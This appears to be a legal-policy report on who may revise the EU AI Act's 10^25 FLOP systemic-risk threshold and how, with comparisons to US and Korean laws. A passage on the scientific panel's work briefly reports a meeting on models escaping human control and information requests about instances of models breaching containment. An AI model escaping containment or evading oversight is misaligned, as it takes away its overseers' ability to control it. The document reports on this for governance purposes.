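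### What a delegated act may change

Article 51(3) covers "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", yet paragraph 1 contains no number. This may be a drafting error. A broad interpretation is that "threshold" includes the level of capability itself, so the Commission could redefine high-impact capabilities. But that definition is in Article 3(64), which Article 51(3) doesn't mention. A narrower and more plausible interpretation is that the Commission may set numerical cut-offs for the benchmarks used under point (a), such as a minimum score on a capability index. The Commission repeats the reference to both paragraphs in its guidelines without explaining it.

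EU law also limits what legislators can delegate. Under Article 290 TFEU, they must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of a delegated power, and they cannot delegate the essential elements of a law. The Court of Justice held in a 2012 case on border surveillance that essential elements include provisions requiring political choices that are the legislature's responsibility. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 should be legally safe, because the legislators expected the initial number to change. Lowering it to 10^23 would be riskier, because nearly every general-purpose model would then be subject to the heavier duties that the legislators intended for a separate class of the most advanced models.

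A delegated act probably could not replace compute with another measure. In *Parliament v Commission*, a 2016 case about transport funding, the Court distinguished a power to amend, which lets the Commission change or repeal non-essential parts of a law, from a power to supplement, which only lets it add detail. Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the thresholds and supplement benchmarks and indicators. The Commission can therefore change the number and add capability tests, but deleting the compute presumption would seem to need a new law. Recital 111 fits this reading, since it also describes benchmarks as a supplement to the threshold.

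The Commission could try to get around the limit by raising the compute threshold to 10^30, which no developer is near, and relying on benchmarks. That would be hard to defend, because a threshold no model reaches doesn't reflect the state of the art.

Adding indicators could still change the system considerably. The Commission could use test scores like those Hobbhahn and colleagues propose to identify efficient models below 10^25. It might also add an indicator based on user numbers, since recital 111 allows thresholds and benchmarks to reflect how many people a model may affect. It is less clear whether the Commission could use benchmarks to narrow the presumption, for example by applying it only to models that exceed both 10^25 and a minimum score. That would add a condition to paragraph 2, which goes further than changing its number.

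### From evidence to a binding number

The procedure starts with evidence, but the AI Act does not specify what form that evidence must take. Under Recital 111, the AI Office should engage with scientists, industry, civil society and other experts. The AI Office also has data that outsiders lack. According to the guidelines, a provider should report its model's estimated training compute to two significant figures and describe how it made the estimate. For models below the threshold, the AI Office needs other sources, such as the Joint Research Centre's studies.

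The Commission then drafts the act and consults experts chosen by each member state, as Article 97(4) requires. These experts advise but do not vote. Under the EU institutions' 2016 agreement on better law-making, experts from Parliament and the Council may attend the meetings. If the Commission later changes the substance of the draft, the national experts must have a chance to respond to the new version. The Commission also usually publishes draft delegated acts for four weeks of public comment. Article 97 does not require this, but skipping it for such a contested threshold would invite criticism.

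After adopting the act, the Commission must notify Parliament and the Council at the same time. They have three months to object, and either can extend the period by three more months. The act can take effect sooner only if both tell the Commission they will not object.

Neither Parliament nor the Council can change the proposed figure. If the Commission chooses 10^26 and Parliament prefers 5 × 10^25, Parliament has to accept 10^26 or block the act and leave the threshold at 10^25. Under Article 290, Parliament can block the act only by a majority of all its members, which is 361 of 720, however many attend. The Council needs a qualified majority. These rules favour the Commission, because the new figure takes effect unless Parliament or the Council reaches the required majority. But if an objection succeeds, the Commission has to start again, and the old threshold applies in the meantime.

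If nobody objects, the Commission publishes the act in the EU's Official Journal. EU regulations normally take effect on the twentieth day after publication, though an act can set a different date.

### A realistic timetable

The AI Act fixes only the length of the objection period. The other times in this table are assumptions, and they apply if the Commission treats the revision as urgent and already has most of the evidence.

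| Stage | Rule or usual practice | Assumed time | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and drafting | No fixed time | 2 months | 2 months |
| National experts and public comment, in parallel | Four weeks for public comment | 1 month | 3 months |
| Internal approval, translation and adoption | No fixed time | 1 month | 4 months |
| Objection period | 3 months, or 6 if extended | 3 months | 7 months |
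| Publication and entry into force | Twentieth day after publication, unless the act sets another date | Half a month | 7.5 months |

If the Commission started in early October 2026, a new threshold would be in force around late May 2027, about seven and a half months later. The process would take five and a half months if Parliament and the Council both cleared the act after one month, and ten and a half if either extended the objection period.

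The threshold would therefore be out of date on its first day if the Commission matched it to the evidence it had at the start. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs would be about 2.7 times larger after seven and a half months and 4.1 times larger after ten and a half. A threshold meant to track a fixed level of capability would be off by a factor of about two after seven and a half months if efficiency grows threefold a year, and by a factor of about four if it grows tenfold. The Commission should set the threshold for the middle of the period in which it expects it to apply.

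This timetable also makes it difficult to revise the threshold twice a year, as Erben and colleagues recommend. The Commission would have to start each revision before the previous one took effect. If Parliament or the Council extended the objection period, national experts would also be discussing a new figure while the last one was still open to objection. Yearly revisions look more practical. The Commission could also adopt a single delegated act with several figures, each applying from a different date. Providers could then plan ahead, and the Commission could amend a later figure if the forecast behind it proved wrong. A company might object that the later figures reflect a forecast rather than the state of the art, so the Commission would need to justify them carefully.

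Article 97 has no emergency procedure. Some other EU laws let an urgent delegated act take effect immediately, with any objection coming afterwards. If a new training method suddenly made it possible to train dangerous models with far less compute, the Commission would have to designate models one by one while it prepared a lower threshold.

### When the power expires

The Commission's power to amend the threshold runs for five years from 1 August 2024. It must report on its use of the power by about the end of October 2028, nine months before the term ends. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects by about the end of April 2029, three months before the term ends.

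Either Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time. The revocation takes effect the day after its publication, or on a later date set in the decision. Delegated acts already in force remain valid, so revocation can't undo a threshold change. It would keep the current threshold in place until legislators changed it or delegated the power again, so it would be a poor way to protest against an outdated threshold.

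Regulation 2026/1744 did not change these terms for the threshold. It rewrote three paragraphs of Article 97 to add two unrelated powers, which have their own five-year term from 27 July 2026. It did not amend Articles 51, 52, 68 or 90, or Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating models. It also added a requirement that the AI Office receive adequate resources, subject to the normal budget process. Those resources could indirectly help with revisions, because measuring efficiency and testing models below the threshold both take staff.

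### What the experts can and cannot do

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 68* page says the scientific panel's tasks include advising on the classification of models with systemic risk and helping to develop benchmarks and other ways to evaluate capabilities. Advice on classification could include proposing a new compute threshold, though the page doesn't list that specifically.

The panel is well suited to the job. The European Commission lists compute measurement among the panel members' areas of expertise. The members include Marius Hobbhahn and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who each co-wrote one of the Joint Research Centre studies on classifying models. Members can't work for AI providers or have contracts with them that could compromise the members' independence.

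*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's working rules. After consulting the panel's chair, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur to lead each task and two contributors. Members can also start work on their own initiative, including an opinion on the threshold, but they are paid only for tasks that the AI Office requested. The Commission decides whether to reappoint members after two years.

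To seek unpublished compute figures from a provider, a rapporteur needs the support of at least a third of the panel, or 20 of its 60 members, to ask the Commission to request them. The AI Office then decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees and the Commission obtains the figures, only the rapporteur and contributors may see them, so the rest of the panel would have to judge a proposed threshold without them.

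The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. A majority of the panel, at least 31 of its 60 members, must support the alert. The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert and may close it without taking action. The panel has had this power only since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 90* page.

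A series of alerts about capable models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations would be good evidence that the threshold was too high, even though an alert can't be about the threshold itself. The panel has no equivalent way to show that the threshold is too low, because that would mean identifying harmless models above it.

These provisions do not require the Commission to ask for the panel's advice on the threshold, follow it, or explain why it disagrees. The act gives more weight to advice elsewhere. For example, when the Commission assesses codes of practice for general-purpose models, it must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states. A similar duty towards the panel would leave the final decision with the Commission but make a clear recommendation harder to ignore.

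The panel's influence therefore depends mostly on publicity. Its secretariat, which the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre provide, must publish opinions and recommendations unless they would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or the EU's strategic interests. If a published opinion gave a specific number, Parliament and the Council could compare it with the Commission's proposal. That opinion could also help a claimant who sued the Commission for failing to act.

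### Ways to avoid amending the threshold

The quickest way to reduce the number of covered models is to accept more of the rebuttals providers can submit with their notifications under Article 52(2). The European Commission lets a provider use actual or predicted benchmark results to argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. Because it doesn't treat high-impact capabilities as a fixed level, a model slightly above 10^25 becomes easier to exempt as the most advanced models improve.

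Rebuttals can therefore exempt some of the models that a higher threshold would exclude, but only one at a time. The provider must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Safeguards don't count as grounds for exemption, because the Commission treats them as ways to manage a risk that still exists. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, the provider has a right to see the file and respond first. Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision. The procedure is meant for exceptional cases and would be strained if most providers above the threshold used it.

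The Commission can designate capable models that fall below the threshold. Recital 111 gives examples of the criteria in Annex XIII, including the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and end users, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. The provider's extra duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons, and it can ask again six months after a refusal.

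The Commission can amend Annex XIII by delegated act to specify or update its criteria. It could add criteria such as inference compute or the use of a more capable model's outputs in training. This would take as long as changing the threshold, because Article 97 applies to both. It would also affect providers less, because a model that met the new criteria would be classified as having systemic risk only after the Commission designated it individually. An amended annex could help the Commission justify designations, but the Commission would still have to find the models.

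The 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models is faster to change because it is only in the Commission's guidelines. The Commission can revise it without a delegated act, and Parliament and the Council have no chance to object. The Commission opened a consultation on the guidelines on 22 April 2025, presented a draft to member states on 30 June and issued the final text on 18 July, 87 days after the consultation opened. During that time it raised the threshold from 10^22 because its examples of models below 10^23 were research projects by non-commercial groups.

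That speed comes with less legal certainty. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page describes the guidelines as not legally binding, though they will guide enforcement. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The 10^23 threshold also allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 operations isn't general-purpose if transcribing speech is all it can do well, while an unusually versatile model below 10^23 may be.

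The Commission can't use guidelines to change the 10^25 threshold, because that number is in the act. But it could announce that it will normally accept a provider's rebuttal if the model scores below a certain level on a benchmark. It could also change which computation it expects providers to count, although recital 111 limits this by including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. Counting less computation would have much the same effect as raising the threshold.

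These tools work better for relaxing the threshold than for tightening it, because the Commission can tell many providers at once how to get an exemption but has to designate models below the threshold one by one. It therefore has less need for a delegated act to raise the threshold than to lower it.

### Models that providers have already notified

Articles 51, 52 and 97 contain no transitional rules for a change in the threshold. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 after a provider had notified a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the presumption would no longer apply to that model. The model would not automatically leave the systemic-risk class, however, because classification under Article 51(1)(a) depends on capabilities. The provider would keep its duties if the model still matched the most advanced models. Otherwise, the Commission should remove the model from the public list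 of models with systemic risk, which Article 52(6) requires it to keep up to date.

The act gives that provider no clear way to ask for removal. It can submit a rebuttal only with its notification, and the right to request a reassessment after six months applies only to models that the Commission designated. A provider has the same problem if its model falls behind the frontier while the threshold stays the same.

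A lower threshold would affect models already on the market. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations, would exceed a threshold of 10^24. Article 51(2) makes no exception for models trained before a change, so a provider offering such a model in the EU would probably have to notify the Commission within two weeks of the new threshold taking effect. The provider could still test the model and report incidents, but better security at the company would achieve little if people had already downloaded the weights.

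Changing the threshold would also affect companies that modify other firms' models. Under the guidelines, if such a company can't find out or estimate how much compute went into a model with systemic risk, it should use a third of the Article 51(2) threshold to decide whether it has become a provider itself. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would increase that figure from about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to 3.3 × 10^25 without any revision of the guidelines.

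The Commission could deal with most of these problems in the delegated act. If it raises the threshold, it could commit to reviewing by a set date every listed model between the old and new numbers. If it lowers the threshold, it could delay when the new number applies. The AI Act's legislators did something similar when they gave providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 two more years to comply.

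## What the EU has done about its threshold since 2023

The Commission has had the power to amend the 10^25 threshold since August 2024, but apparently had not used it by December 2026, almost halfway through the power's first five-year term. Neither the press nor the Commission's news pages seem to have reported a draft delegated act, a public consultation on one or an adopted amendment. The Commission may have done preparatory work in private, but it could not have adopted an act without sending it to Parliament and the Council.

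### How the negotiators arrived at 10^25

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) proposed a threshold of 10^26 less than two weeks before the legislators reached final agreement on the AI Act. The document is a note of 28 November from the Council's Presidency, the government that chairs its meetings. It also proposed a second test, under which a general-purpose model would fall into the systemic-risk class if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it, regardless of how much compute its developer had used.

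By 7 December, the compute threshold had fallen to 10^25, according to a compromise document seen by the news site Euractiv and cited in Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). In that document, the number of business users was only one of several criteria for designating individual models. The negotiators don't seem to have published a reason for the tenfold cut, but they may have wanted the class to include some models from the start. No developer had reported a model at 10^26, so without the user test the old threshold would have covered nothing until the Commission designated a model.

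The Presidency also preferred to revise the number through implementing acts, because a committee of national officials normally votes on these, which gives member states more say. Parliament wanted delegated acts in some of the disputed cases, and the final law uses them for the threshold. Under either procedure only the Commission can start a revision, so a government that wants a new threshold has to persuade it.

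The legislators also made the wording firmer. In the Presidency's draft, the Commission "is empowered" to update the thresholds, whereas under Article 51(3) it "shall" amend them when necessary. This change further supports reading the final text as an obligation. The draft had two numerical thresholds, which may be why Article 51(3) still refers to "thresholds" although only the compute figure remains.

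One early complaint was that 10^25 was too high. On 9 December, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) wrote that, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it.

### Requests for a higher number in 2025

By mid-2025, Epoch AI's list had 33 models above the threshold, and most of the pressure was to raise it. The Commission probably already had expert advice to do so. The Joint Research Centre (2025) ran a pool of outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025, working closely with the AI Office. One of the resulting studies, by Erben and colleagues, recommended a threshold of 10^26, the figure negotiators had dropped in 2023.

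The Centre published the studies in October 2025, but it says the pool's work had already informed the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which kept the threshold at 10^25. The studies do not bind the Commission. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), for example, includes a notice that its contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

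On 10 July 2025, the Commission published its code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act's duties for general-purpose models. The nine independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, issued a statement the same day. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they had assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They accepted that the 10^25 threshold may have been appropriate when the act passed, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed it within a few years.

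The nine experts suggested that the Commission update the threshold, give providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, and explore capability-based thresholds. They said it could also announce that it would apply the duties only to risks specific to the most advanced models, which would narrow the law's effect without changing the threshold. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) summarises the first request as "increasing" the threshold. The experts wrote "updating", though an increase is the natural reading, since they complain that the threshold covers too many models.

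Providers could already contest the presumption under the act, so the request was for a faster and more dependable procedure.

The 10^25 threshold still covered every frontier model at the time, according to *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary by Henry Papadatos, who had contributed feedback on the code. The experts worried that the threshold would soon cover many lesser models as well.

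France and Germany wanted a higher threshold for a different reason: they hoped to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. His report also names Bengio among the experts who favoured a revision combined with a rebuttal mechanism. Both camps wanted to change the threshold, but their aims could lead to different numbers. The Commission would look at the world's leading developers if it wanted to limit the duties to 5 to 15 providers. If it wanted to spare French and German firms, it would have to consider the size of their own training runs, and might have to raise the threshold again each time they trained something larger.

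The Commission intended to tell national governments about its plan to update the threshold at the AI Board meeting on 18 September 2025. Bertuzzi added that the Commission preferred not to tie the threshold to its broader simplification of EU digital rules. By the end of July 2025, the Commission reportedly had a plan, two of the largest member states wanted a higher threshold, and prominent safety experts supported a revision.

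### From a priority to no commitment

In early February 2026, the Commission set out its priorities for that year's secondary legislation under the AI Act in an internal note. They included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on MLex's account of the note. The top priority was an implementing act on the procedure for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, including safeguards and fines.

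The Commission "de-prioritised" systemic-risk criteria, although LexisNexis adds that this may not rule out adopting them in 2026. If these are the Annex XIII criteria for designating models, the Commission's order of work favoured relaxing the rules over tightening them, because it would review a threshold that many people thought too low before improving its main tool for applying the rules to capable models below that threshold.

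A review can also leave the threshold unchanged. In April, four months before the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin, Bertuzzi reported that it still hadn't committed to an update.

Parliament and the Council could have changed the threshold themselves when they amended the AI Act in 2026, but they left Article 51 as it was. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, they postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems partly because technical standards were late. Leaving Article 51 unchanged matched the Commission's earlier wish to handle the threshold separately, but it also meant that any change would have to come from the Commission.

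The scientific panel could not advise on any of this because it had no members until June 2026. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reported that the Commission published the panel's founding rules on 10 March 2025. The Commission's call for applicants that June, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), listed "compute measurements and thresholds" among the expertise sought. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 members on 1 June 2026.

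Three of them, Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, are among the nine chairs and vice-chairs named on the title page of the code's safety chapter (European Commission, 2025). The panel therefore includes people who, a year earlier, had publicly asked the Commission to revise the threshold. They can start an opinion on it without a request.

### Enforcement and the panel's first months

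The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, with the threshold still at 10^25. The AI Office first used them on 29 August, when it sent two sets of information requests. According to Mondaq, one set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

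Neither set concerned the threshold, according to Mondaq. But the AI Office could use the same power to gather evidence for a revision. It can require providers to hand over the technical documentation that the act makes them keep, which includes the compute used in training. This would give it figures for some models below 10^25. However, the act exempts many open-source models from this duty, so the AI Office would still have to estimate the compute of some efficient models itself.

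The panel has spent much of its time on incidents. According to the European Commission, it held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 on models escaping human control. The meeting also covered how well people can monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. These covered every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and safety practices as a result.

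The panel met again on 23 November, for the first time in person. In the morning, the AI Office described its first enforcement actions and the priorities for which it needed scientific advice, and it invited members to propose their own topics. The panel spent the afternoon planning its initial work on evaluations; cyber risk; manipulation and related social risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* does not mention the compute threshold or the classification of models, although classification is part of the panel's remit.

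A short news item can leave things out, so the threshold may still have come up. The work on evaluations could also help later, because the Commission needs good capability tests to judge which models belong in the class. But if the panel had already begun preparing a recommendation on the number, the published list of work areas would probably include it.

### Why the number has not changed

The Commission does not appear to have explained publicly why it has not changed the threshold. The act sets no deadline for doing so. Reports document several pressures on the Commission, but the link between them and the delay is an inference.

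Competing priorities are the most likely explanation. The February note put enforcement procedure first, and enforcement has since created urgent work for both the AI Office and the panel. The nine experts had warned in July 2025 that AI Office staff were constantly meeting urgent deadlines, so following the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job". They wanted a dedicated foresight unit and 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit. In July 2026, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. But the February note also listed the threshold review as a priority, so the Commission had not forgotten it or planned to postpone it.

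Weak evidence is a plausible reason for caution, but no public document shows that the Commission relied on that reason. Disagreement over how fast algorithms improve is a stronger argument against lowering the threshold than against raising it. To raise it, the Commission mainly needs to know how many models exceed the current threshold, which it learns from the notifications it receives about them, and how those models compare with the best ones.

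Bertuzzi's April report presents the issue as a test of how adaptable rules can be while remaining legally predictable. This is the journalist's framing, and the published summary does not attribute it to the Commission. Predictability is a stronger objection to lowering the threshold than to raising it, because lowering it would impose new duties on companies that had planned to stay below it. Raising it would mostly remove duties, though a provider just below the new threshold might be unsure whether its model still counted as one of the most advanced.

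Industrial policy explains the demand for a revision better than it explains the delay. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to help local firms, and Papadatos mentions a letter from 46 technology executives seeking a two-year pause in the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission may have worried that raising the threshold would look like a concession to these governments and executives. That would fit its wish to keep the issue separate from simplification, but no published source confirms this motive.

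Until August 2026, the Commission also couldn't fine providers of general-purpose models, so an outdated threshold mattered less to them. That reason for the delay no longer applies. The length of the delegated-act procedure explains some of the delay, but not why more than a year passed after the experts' statement without a public draft.

If the threshold is meant to cover only the most advanced models, the delay in revising it has so far mostly placed duties on too many providers, which is a safer mistake than covering too few. The delay has also left the problem of efficient models below 10^25 FLOP unsolved.

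If the Commission began drafting in January 2027 and met the seven-and-a-half-month timetable, a new threshold would apply from about mid-August, more than three and a half years after negotiators agreed on 10^25. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, it would increase more than 350-fold in that time.

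## Who may change the threshold under other national and state laws

No other government seems to have revised a compute threshold for advanced AI either. Since 2023, a US president, three US states and South Korea have all chosen 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, but they differ on who can revise it. President Biden gave that power to a cabinet secretary, a vetoed California bill would have given it to a state agency, and South Korea allows changes by presidential decree. In California, New York and Illinois, an agency advises, but only the legislature can change the threshold. In the EU, the Commission decides unless Parliament or the Council objects.

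| Instrument | Number | Who may change it | On what evidence | How often | Must experts be heard? | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 as an interim figure | Secretary of Commerce | Not specified | "As needed on a regular basis" | No, but four other senior officials had to be | No; revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 and more than $100 million in training cost | Government Operations Agency, by regulation | Criteria set out in the bill | By 1 January 2027, then yearly | The agency was to house a Board of Frontier Models | Vetoed |
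| California SB 53 | 10^26; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | Recent evidence, other laws' thresholds, ease of applying and checking the definition | Advice by 1 January 2027, then yearly | Stakeholders, including academics | Not by August 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Legislature, advised by an office in the Department of Financial Services | Not specified | Report yearly from January 2028 | No | No; takes effect January 2027 |
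| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Legislature, advised by the state's emergency management agency | Not specified | Report by 1 January 2029, then yearly | No, but the Attorney General must be | No; takes effect January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 and two further conditions | President, by decree | Ministry's draft and public comments | At any time | Through public comment | Not by August 2026 |

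The five thresholds of 10^26 were not chosen independently. The footnotes of *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* show that SB 1047 defined its models in the same words as the executive order, and the later state laws kept that wording. The Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that the Korean figure follows a US national security memorandum. Four laws now use a number that the White House meant as a stopgap.

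### The executive order

Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report, and applied a threshold of 10^26 operations until the Secretary did so. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note from the law firm Fenwick & West, points out that the order used the same threshold to identify models that might help with cyberattacks. This second rule covered only models trained in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations a second. The Secretary would therefore have had to keep several linked figures up to date. Developers were also learning to spread training over many sites, which could have put a model outside the second rule however much compute it used.

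In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a lasting reporting rule that kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for models. It never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, almost fifteen months after Biden signed it. The Secretary of Commerce could have changed the threshold faster than any legislature, but a new president could revoke both the threshold and the Secretary's power to change it in a day.

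### California

SB 1047 would have required the Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the definition of a covered model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to LegiPlex, a legislation tracker. California State Assembly committee staff had earlier proposed giving this power to a body called the Frontier Model Division.

The agency's power might have achieved little, because the final bill covered a model only if its training also cost more than $100 million. At the prices that Fenwick & West cite, $100 million buys between 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the agency had lowered only the compute figure, even to 10^25, the law would have covered hardly any more models, because cheaper ones would still have failed the cost test. As chips improved, $100 million would have bought more compute each year, so the cost test would have excluded increasingly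 large runs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and expense and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be just as dangerous.

A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the annual duty but replaces the agency's power with advice. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend "whether and how to update" the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department may conclude that no change is necessary, but it must address the question and report to the Legislature. Some summaries make this sound optional, including the National Law Review's, which says the department may recommend updates, and one by California State Assembly staff,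 which says it may offer guidance. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* confirms that only the Legislature can adopt an update, and notes that earlier drafts gave the Attorney General a role.

SB 53 also states the purpose of its threshold, unlike most of these laws. The department must check that "frontier model" still applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", so California has chosen a frontier-relative threshold. But this instruction could justify either raising the threshold more than twelvefold or cutting it in half. The fivefold yearly formula discussed earlier gives 1.25 × 10^27 for December 2026, while a tenth of the largest publicly known training run is 5 × 10^25.

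The department must consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, and align with any federal definition as far as the act's purposes allow. It must also take account of input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It should prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify. These three criteria favour keeping compute as the measure.

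However, the department may lack good evidence. Developers send incident reports and confidential summaries of their risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services instead. That office may share incident reports with other state agencies, but it must restrict the risk summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Unless the department shows that it needs the summaries, it would have to rely on public estimates.

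### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a $100 million cost test, according to BillTrack50's summary. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, uses California's definitions.

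The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text, creates an office in the Department of Financial Services. From January 2028, the office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report that includes "recommended updates to this article, if any". It may also adopt regulations to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine calls this authority broad, and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) also highlights the extra reporting. But neither provision mentions the threshold. The office could probably explain how to count computation or demand more information from companies the act already covers, but replacing the number the legislature wrote into the definition would go well beyond implementing the act.

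Another New York State Senate bill would require the office to review a set of regulations every year in light of new science, technical advances and incidents, after consulting developers and civil society. This process comes closer to a standing expert review, but the bill does not appear to have become law.

Illinois copied most of this. The General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Attorney General, to report by 1 January 2029 and every year after that. The report must include any recommended updates to the act. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest training runs by January 2029 will be about 4,000 times larger than when Biden first set the threshold. The legislature can amend the threshold sooner, without waiting for a report.

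The New York office and the Illinois agency should be better informed than California's department because they receive the incident reports and risk summaries themselves. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also hire independent auditors and send the agency a redacted copy of each audit. But none of the three state laws requires reports about models below 10^26, so an agency that relied on these documents would learn much more about whether the threshold is too low than about whether it is too high.

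### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32, "Obligation to ensure AI safety" (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026), leaves the compute figure to a decree that the science ministry drafts and the president signs. The ministry opened its draft to public comment on 12 November 2025 and closed the consultation on 22 December, and the decree took effect one month later (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, 2026). The process took ten weeks from the start of public comment to entry into force, whereas the same steps would take about five and a half months on the timetable estimated for the EU.

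The draft reflected the views of industry, civic groups, experts and other ministries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. Experts could therefore influence the threshold, but their comments had no more formal weight in the consultation than anyone else's.

The government can amend the decree quickly. It approved a revised version on 14 July 2026, less than six months after the original. The changes listed in MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) concern matters such as public procurement and support for start-ups. The threshold was still 10^26 in August.

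That figure comes from BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), a filing with the ministry by a software lobby group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. According to BSA, a model that meets the compute threshold is covered only if it also uses state-of-the-art technology and risks a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. In March 2026 the ministry set up a study group of academics, industry associations and civil society groups to look for ways to improve the act. BSA, which takes part, expects the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right criterion. It wants the ministry to delay new safety rules until the group has done so, which gives it a reason to stress how much might change.

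One of those rules would affect the threshold without amending the decree. The ministry's draft notice counts all computation related to training, including data preprocessing and fine-tuning, but lets companies leave out computation that did not materially improve the model's performance. BSA complains that the draft doesn't define "materially". A definition that let companies leave out more computation would in effect raise the threshold.

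Korea also seems to have set its threshold with future models in mind. The Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that no model yet met it, but Epoch AI's estimate of Grok-3's training compute was already well above it. The ministry may have been relying on officially confirmed figures.

### Deciding, advising and having to look

A legislature that keeps the power to change the threshold will usually change it late. Most new California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, so a change the department recommended on 1 January 2027 would normally apply from January 2028. At fivefold annual growth, the largest training runs would use five times as much compute by then, compared with less than 40% more over the ten weeks that South Korea needed.

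Legislatures can move faster when the terms are already agreed. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act, which replaced the entire article, including its definitions, 80 days after its introduction. But the governor had negotiated its contents beforehand. A proposal to change the threshold would more often begin with a disagreement about whether to raise or lower it.

The wording of the duty to review could matter as much as who decides. New York's office and the Illinois agency could each publish a complete report every year without examining the 10^26 threshold, because they have to include updates only if they have any to recommend. California's department has to say whether the definition still fits. Its advice isn't binding, but legislators who want a new number will have an official document to cite, and their opponents will have to explain why the department is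 wrong. The New York and Illinois legislatures could get the same benefit by requiring each report to assess the threshold.

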